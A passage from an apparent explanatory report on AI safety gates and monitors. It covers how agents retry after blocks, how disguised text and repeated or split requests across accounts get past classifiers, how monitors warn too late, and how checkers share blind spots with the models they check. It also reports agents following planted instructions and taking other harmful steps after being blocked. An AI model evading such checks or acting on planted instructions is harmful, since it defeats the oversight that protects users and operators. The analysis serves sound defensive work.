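The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so the 13.6% may be too low for ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. But its data from real use are consistent with careless approval. Users approved 97% of requests for individual actions, and by June 2026 nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval each time.

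Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who choose manual approval may do different work, and because a model graded the harm.

Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of the individual actions it asked to take. Some of that gap must come from plans needing more correction, since most individual commands are harmless. Still, a plan gives the user a real decision to make, unlike the fortieth request to run a routine command.

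For the office agent, this suggests asking the user once, just before the payment, and showing the amount, the supplier's name, and a warning if the account number differs from last month's. Asking less often will probably not be enough, because even early in a session the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The final check should also include a safeguard that doesn't depend on the user's attention, such as a spending cap or a delay during which the user can still cancel.

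### The stop function in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require a way to stop some AI systems safely. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a *high-risk* system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Among other things, the provider must enable the people responsible, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state", to override or reverse its output, and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

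"High-risk" is a legal category that depends on how a system is used, not on how capable it is. It covers AI used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Paying invoices would probably not make the office agent high-risk, but it could qualify if its owner used it to rank job candidates.

The rules were originally due to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

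| System | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products in Section A of Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Regulated products in Section B of Annex I, including cars and now machinery | Not directly; other laws cover these products |

The Commission must add requirements reflecting Article 14 and the Act's other high-risk rules to the separate machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Cars like Cruise's and Waymo's would fall under the EU's vehicle laws. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

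Article 14 does not define a safe state, so providers will have to work out what it means for each use. Suppose an employer stops a recruitment agent after noticing that it is wrongly rejecting older applicants. If the agent emails each rejection as it goes, 300 of 800 applicants may already have received one, and some will have accepted another job before the employer can write to them again. If it holds its decisions as drafts instead, all 800 applications are still open when it stops.

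## How gates fail when users and models adapt to them

Users and agents usually try something else after a gate stops them. Developers mostly measure a gate's error rates on fixed examples, where nothing follows a block. In use, each block changes the gate's later inputs, so those error rates may not hold.

Ray illustrates this with a small invented model. An agent proposes an action, and a classifier gives it a high score 40% of the time and a low score the other 60%. High-scoring proposals break the policy 80% of the time and low-scoring ones 20%. If the gate allows the proposal, the task ends. If it blocks the proposal, the agent makes a second one, which always gets a low score. But the second proposal breaks the policy 60% of the time if the first scored high, and only 2% of the time if the first scored low.

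The obvious gate blocks proposals with high scores and allows those with low ones. With no gate, 44% of tasks would include a violation. If we tested the gate only on first proposals, we would expect it to reduce this to 12%, because it misses only the violations among low-scoring proposals. But after each block the agent tries again, and the gate allows the second proposal because its score is low. These second proposals add violations in 24% of tasks, for a total of 36%. The gate therefore achieves only a quarter of the expected reduction.

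A gate that remembers earlier scores can do much better. If the developer tolerates violations in 5% of tasks, the number of harmless proposals the gate has to block depends on what it can take into account:

| What the gate takes into account | Harmless proposals blocked per task |
|---|---|
| The current score | 1.14 |
| The current score and whether this is a second proposal | 0.86 |
| Everything so far | 0.55 |

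A gate with a memory can block a second proposal if the first scored high and allow it if the first scored low. For a real agent, this suggests treating a retry as more suspicious when the blocked action looked clearly forbidden. But the probabilities are invented, so the table doesn't predict how much a memory would help in practice.

### Running the same agent with and without a gate

In Ray's runs with a real agent, described earlier, a strict gate reduced successful planted attacks from 45 to 4 and a lighter one reduced them to 30. Those totals don't show whether a gate also causes some attacks to succeed. Ray therefore reran 389 combinations of task and attack and compared the outcome of each one with and without a gate:

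| Gate | Attacks that succeeded only without it | Attacks that succeeded only with it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34 | 5 |
| Lighter | 29 | 22 |

The strict gate clearly helped. The lighter one seems to have caused almost as many attacks as it prevented. Ray attributes this to the agent trying a different approach after a block, which may lead it to carry out a different harmful step.

Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Without any gate, the same 389 combinations produced 45 successful attacks in the first set of runs and 38 in the second, so at least seven outcomes changed for reasons unrelated to gates. The strict gate's five extra attacks could easily be due to chance. The lighter gate's 22 are harder to explain that way, but a second ungated run of each combination would have been a better comparison.

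A gate can also reduce task completion without preventing any successful attacks. In one group of 560 office tasks, no attack succeeded with or without a gate. The strict gate still blocked 85% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Good results on fixed examples didn't carry over to live use either. In Ray's fixed tests, Gemma-2-9B was one of the better judges at telling harmful instructions from harmless ones. As a live gate on banking tasks, it blocked up to 35% of tool calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 in 144 runs, which could be chance. The best way to find out whether a gate helps is to run the same tasks with and without it, several times each.

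### Disguises and the robustness margin

Attackers can also change the text that a gate reads without changing the action itself. Ray calls the most that any allowed disguise can raise the miss rate the *robustness margin*, η. Suppose a developer sets a gate so that at most a share δ of tasks will include a missed violation, and each task has *H* steps. An attacker can then raise that share to at most

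$$\delta + H\eta$$

With a 5% target, 20 steps and a margin of one percentage point, the limit rises from 5% to 25%. A stricter target can't compensate, because the disguise alone can add one percentage point to the miss rate at each step, four times the 0.25% that the target allows. For most of the judges Ray tested, the phrase claiming an administrator's approval raised misses so much that the limit guarantees nothing.

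The most reliable remedy is to base the gate's decision on something other than the text wherever possible. A forged invoice that looks approved doesn't change the total that the office agent has paid that supplier today, so a daily spending cap still holds. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for decisions that depend on meaning, such as whether an email reveals personal information.

### Why repeated attempts get through

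The formula for an agent's retries also applies to people who try to get past a gate. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 400 attempts succeeds is $1-0.99^{400}$, or about 98%. A gate that stops 99% of attempts is therefore weak protection against anyone who can make hundreds of them.

The attempts are probably not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. If the gate always gives the same verdict on the same text, a blocked request sent 400 times will never get through, and the formula greatly overstates the risk. Slightly reworded requests fall between identical and independent attempts, because a classifier tends to make the same mistakes on similar texts.

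The formula understates the risk if the attacker learns from each block. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt. The attacker then has an even chance of at least one success after 29 attempts, compared with 69 if the chance stays at 1%. In simulations in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), attackers who learned from the gate's decisions succeeded about twice as often as those who followed a fixed plan. The formula therefore probably overstates the risk from software that blindly retries and understates the risk from a determined person.

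### Limits, charges and stored traffic

The simplest defence against repetition is to limit each account. If a service closes an account after ten blocks, someone with a 1% chance per attempt has only about a 10% chance of success. With 40 accounts, that chance rises to 98%. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but the figure doesn't show how many of those people opened another account.

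A company can also charge for refusals. Anthropic usually charges nothing when a classifier refuses a request before the model has written anything, although the request still counts towards the customer's rate limits. It does charge for refusals about biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and Anthropic says these are the categories where it measured few false blocks as of September 2026. Refusals about cybersecurity remain free unless the model has already started to answer.

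Anthropic's launch price for Fable 5 was $10 per million input tokens, so a refused request of 1,000 tokens cost one cent. At that price, four hundred attempts would cost $4, which would hardly deter a serious attacker. A million would cost $10,000, so the charge matters mainly to people who automate attempts on a very large scale. Someone using a stolen key doesn't pay, though the bill might alert the key's owner.

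Honest users also pay for false blocks in these categories, and if they use a fallback, they pay for the second model's answer too. False blocks could also be frequent among biologists even if the overall number is low, because biologists are probably a small share of customers.

Reviewing stored traffic is probably the strongest of these measures, because repeated attempts leave a pattern. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 in June 2026, and its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who tries hundreds of barely different versions of one prompt, expecting the gate to let one through eventually. One refusal could easily be a false block, but 300 refusals of nearly identical prompts within an hour are strong evidence of an attack.

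The review also has to be quick. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a review that begins after 50 blocks comes too late about 40% of the time. A late review can still reveal what the attacker received and provide examples for retraining the gate. Anthropic gives no figures for how much charging or retention has reduced attacks, so the case for both rests mainly on reasoning.

### Harm assembled from permitted parts

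Repeated attempts produce a series of blocks, but some harm never triggers one because each request is acceptable on its own. Suppose a company's assistant may tell employees the average salary of any group of nine or more people, but never one person's salary. One employee asks for the average of a ten-person team and learns that it is $60,000. A colleague asks about the same team without its manager and learns that the average is $58,000. Neither answer breaks the policy, but anyone who has both can work out the manager's salary. The ten salaries add up to $600,000 and the other nine to $522,000, so the manager earns $78,000.

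A gate that checks one exchange at a time can't detect this, however good it is, because an honest employee might ask the same question. A gate that checks both questions and links them can answer the first and refuse the second.

Sun and colleagues studied what happens when a service can't tell which requests belong together. Their idealised gate interprets every request correctly and keeps a record of them all, but the service can't tell who combines the answers. If the attacker makes only one attempt, from a new account, the service can be stricter with new accounts as long as honest people keep the same ones for months. If honest people also often arrive on new accounts, the service has to treat them and the attacker alike. An attacker who can retry eventually succeeds in either case, at any low rate of false blocks.

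Sun and colleagues also tested ten practical defences, using 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. Each defence could block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None stopped the attacks within those limits. The test was close to a worst case because the attackers left no trace connecting their accounts, whereas real groups may reuse payment details or work at the same hours. The result still shows that better classification of single requests won't solve the problem. Sun and colleagues conclude that a service also needs something such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers.

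Even within one conversation, a gate may detect harm at the wrong time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 versions of a monitor on about 6,200 agent transcripts. Some contained a harmful task split into innocent-looking requests, and others contained an instruction planted in material the agent read. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored a harmful transcript higher than a harmless one about 95% of the time for split tasks and 99% for planted instructions.

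Pramod and colleagues then counted a warning only if it came after the agent had first committed to something harmful and before it had completed the harm. By that measure, every monitor did poorly on split tasks. A warning that comes too early stops legitimate work, and one that comes after the agent has emailed out the payroll file is too late to prevent the leak and can only help investigators. These monitors therefore seem better suited to reviewing finished sessions than to stopping split tasks as they happen. A language model wrote the agents' side of the transcripts, so the timing of warnings in real use could be better or worse.

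### What wider observation costs in privacy

Connecting requests across sessions requires storing them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says it is "not sufficient" to analyse each interaction separately and then discard the data. Until Fable 5, some organisations used Claude under agreements that Anthropic would not keep their prompts or answers. The 30-day rule ended this arrangement for Anthropic's most capable models.

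To limit the intrusion, Anthropic bars its staff from reading the stored conversations by default and deletes nearly all the data after 30 days. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a log they can't alter records every access.

Many customers found this unacceptable anyway. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. These customers did not want to misuse the models, but many were legally required to protect other people's information.

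Both large developers responded with systems that look for patterns without showing the content to their own staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that OpenAI previewed in August. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated software examines related interactions together. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the type and severity of the activity but not the text.

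Anthropic announced a similar system in September and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. It stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. This works well for a bank whose employee has lost a password. It works less well if the customer is the suspect, because the suspect then receives the warning. OpenAI's version handles that case better, since OpenAI also receives a signal and can act on it. Neither design seems well suited to a group that spreads its work over several organisations, because each organisation's data stays separate.

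Until its system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable models without data retention for their internal business. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the real-time classifiers still apply to this traffic. But by Anthropic's own reasoning, those classifiers can't detect the most sophisticated misuse, so Anthropic is relying on these customers to be trustworthy. That is probably reasonable for a large bank, but it offers little protection if somebody steals the bank's credentials.

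### Subjects that the rules never considered

Gates also fail when nobody is trying to get past them. People constantly find new uses for an open-ended system, and some of these create dangers that the policy doesn't cover. Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can know all harmful intentions in advance, so any set of rules is incomplete and test results probably overstate real safety.

A gate can also perform much worse on a kind of harm it wasn't built for. Ray used the text classifier Llama Guard to judge agents' actions. Llama Guard caught 85% of violations in one small collection but only 54% of instructions from planted attacks, while blocking about 10% of harmless items in both. Many of the planted instructions call for ordinary actions, such as sending a file, that are wrong only because the user never requested them.

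Judging what the agent does seems to work better than judging what the text is about. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, monitors that looked for harmful content barely beat guessing on planted instructions, scoring the harmful transcript higher than a harmless one only 52% of the time. A monitor that checks whether the user authorised an action doesn't need a separate rule for every subject. Checking authorisation helps much less with text answers, where there may be no action to judge. For those, the developer has to write a new rule for each new danger, retrain the classifier and test it on new examples, because scores on the old examples are a poor guide to how well it catches the new danger.

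### When the gate and the model share a blind spot

A gate is most useful when the model is wrong, but the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose the office agent misses 10% of forged invoices and the classifier that checks its payments misses 5%. If their errors were independent, 0.5% of forgeries would get past both. If the agent missed every forgery that the classifier misses, 5% would get past both, and the agent's judgement would add no protection.

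Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in the models' written answers. With that correlation, 2.1% of the forged invoices would get past both the agent and the classifier, about four times as many as if the errors were independent.

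Choosing models from different companies may not help much. In one of the two comparisons by Gorbett and colleagues, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false statements when they came from different model families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. In the other comparison, the different-family pairs did slightly worse.

Replacing written answers with probes reduced shared mistakes from 13.3% to 9.1% of false statements. The probes' errors were just as correlated, so the reduction came from their higher accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with other probes and written answers with other written answers. Anthropic's gate combines a probe with a text classifier, so this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that the two make usefully different mistakes.

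More accurate checkers are therefore the best-supported remedy, but they may also be more likely to share the mistakes of the models they check. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guesses. The more accurate the models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that people may come to rely on AI checkers just as the checkers' mistakes become harder to notice.

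These studies used factual questions, and judgements about harm could be more or less correlated. But if a company trains both the model and its classifier from the same written policy, the two are likely to share errors, because anything missing from the policy will be missing from both.

A developer can find some mistakes without knowing the right answers by asking each model about a statement and its opposite. If a classifier agrees both that the user authorised a payment and that the user did not, one of its answers must be wrong, so the system can send the payment to a person. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, this kind of check revealed between 5% and 78% of the mistakes that two models shared, depending on the setup. It can't reveal a shared mistake when each model's answers to the statement and its opposite are consistent. For high-stakes actions, it is safer to add a different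 kind of check, such as telephoning the supplier on a number already on file.

### Honest users who reword their requests or leave

Honest people adapt to gates too. A vaccine researcher whose question triggers the biology gate may reword it until it passes. In the records, these attempts look much like those of an attacker testing the gate. If the developer treats every successful rewording as a jailbreak and trains the classifier to block it, the gate will become stricter for the researchers it was already wrongly blocking.

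Other people stop using the system, which can make the gate look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 biologists and 99,000 other people each send ten harmless requests a day. The gate wrongly blocks 20% of the biologists' requests and 0.01% of everyone else's, so the overall false-block rate is 0.21%. If 900 of the biologists leave, the rate falls to 0.03%. The developer might think the gate has improved sevenfold, although it still blocks 20% of the remaining biologists' requests.

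To avoid this mistake, developers should track users as well as requests. They can measure how many people in each field stop using the service after a block, and ask some of them why. They should also have a person judge a sample of reworded requests before training on them. In the dispute over data retention, Anthropic changed its rule within three months, which suggests that developers respond when they learn why customers are staying away. But those customers were large companies with direct access to Anthropic, and a single researcher has much less influence.

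The wording of a refusal can also affect whether people keep using a chatbot. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word, the user either becomes more insistent or stops talking to it. The paper recommends acknowledging the user's position and offering a next step. This is consistent with OpenAI's tests of safe completion, which found a preference for more informative refusals. In biology, a better explanation still doesn't give researchers the detail they need, so verified access is a more direct remedy.

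People can also set off a gate deliberately to disrupt a service, which is another reason to limit the consequences of any single stop.
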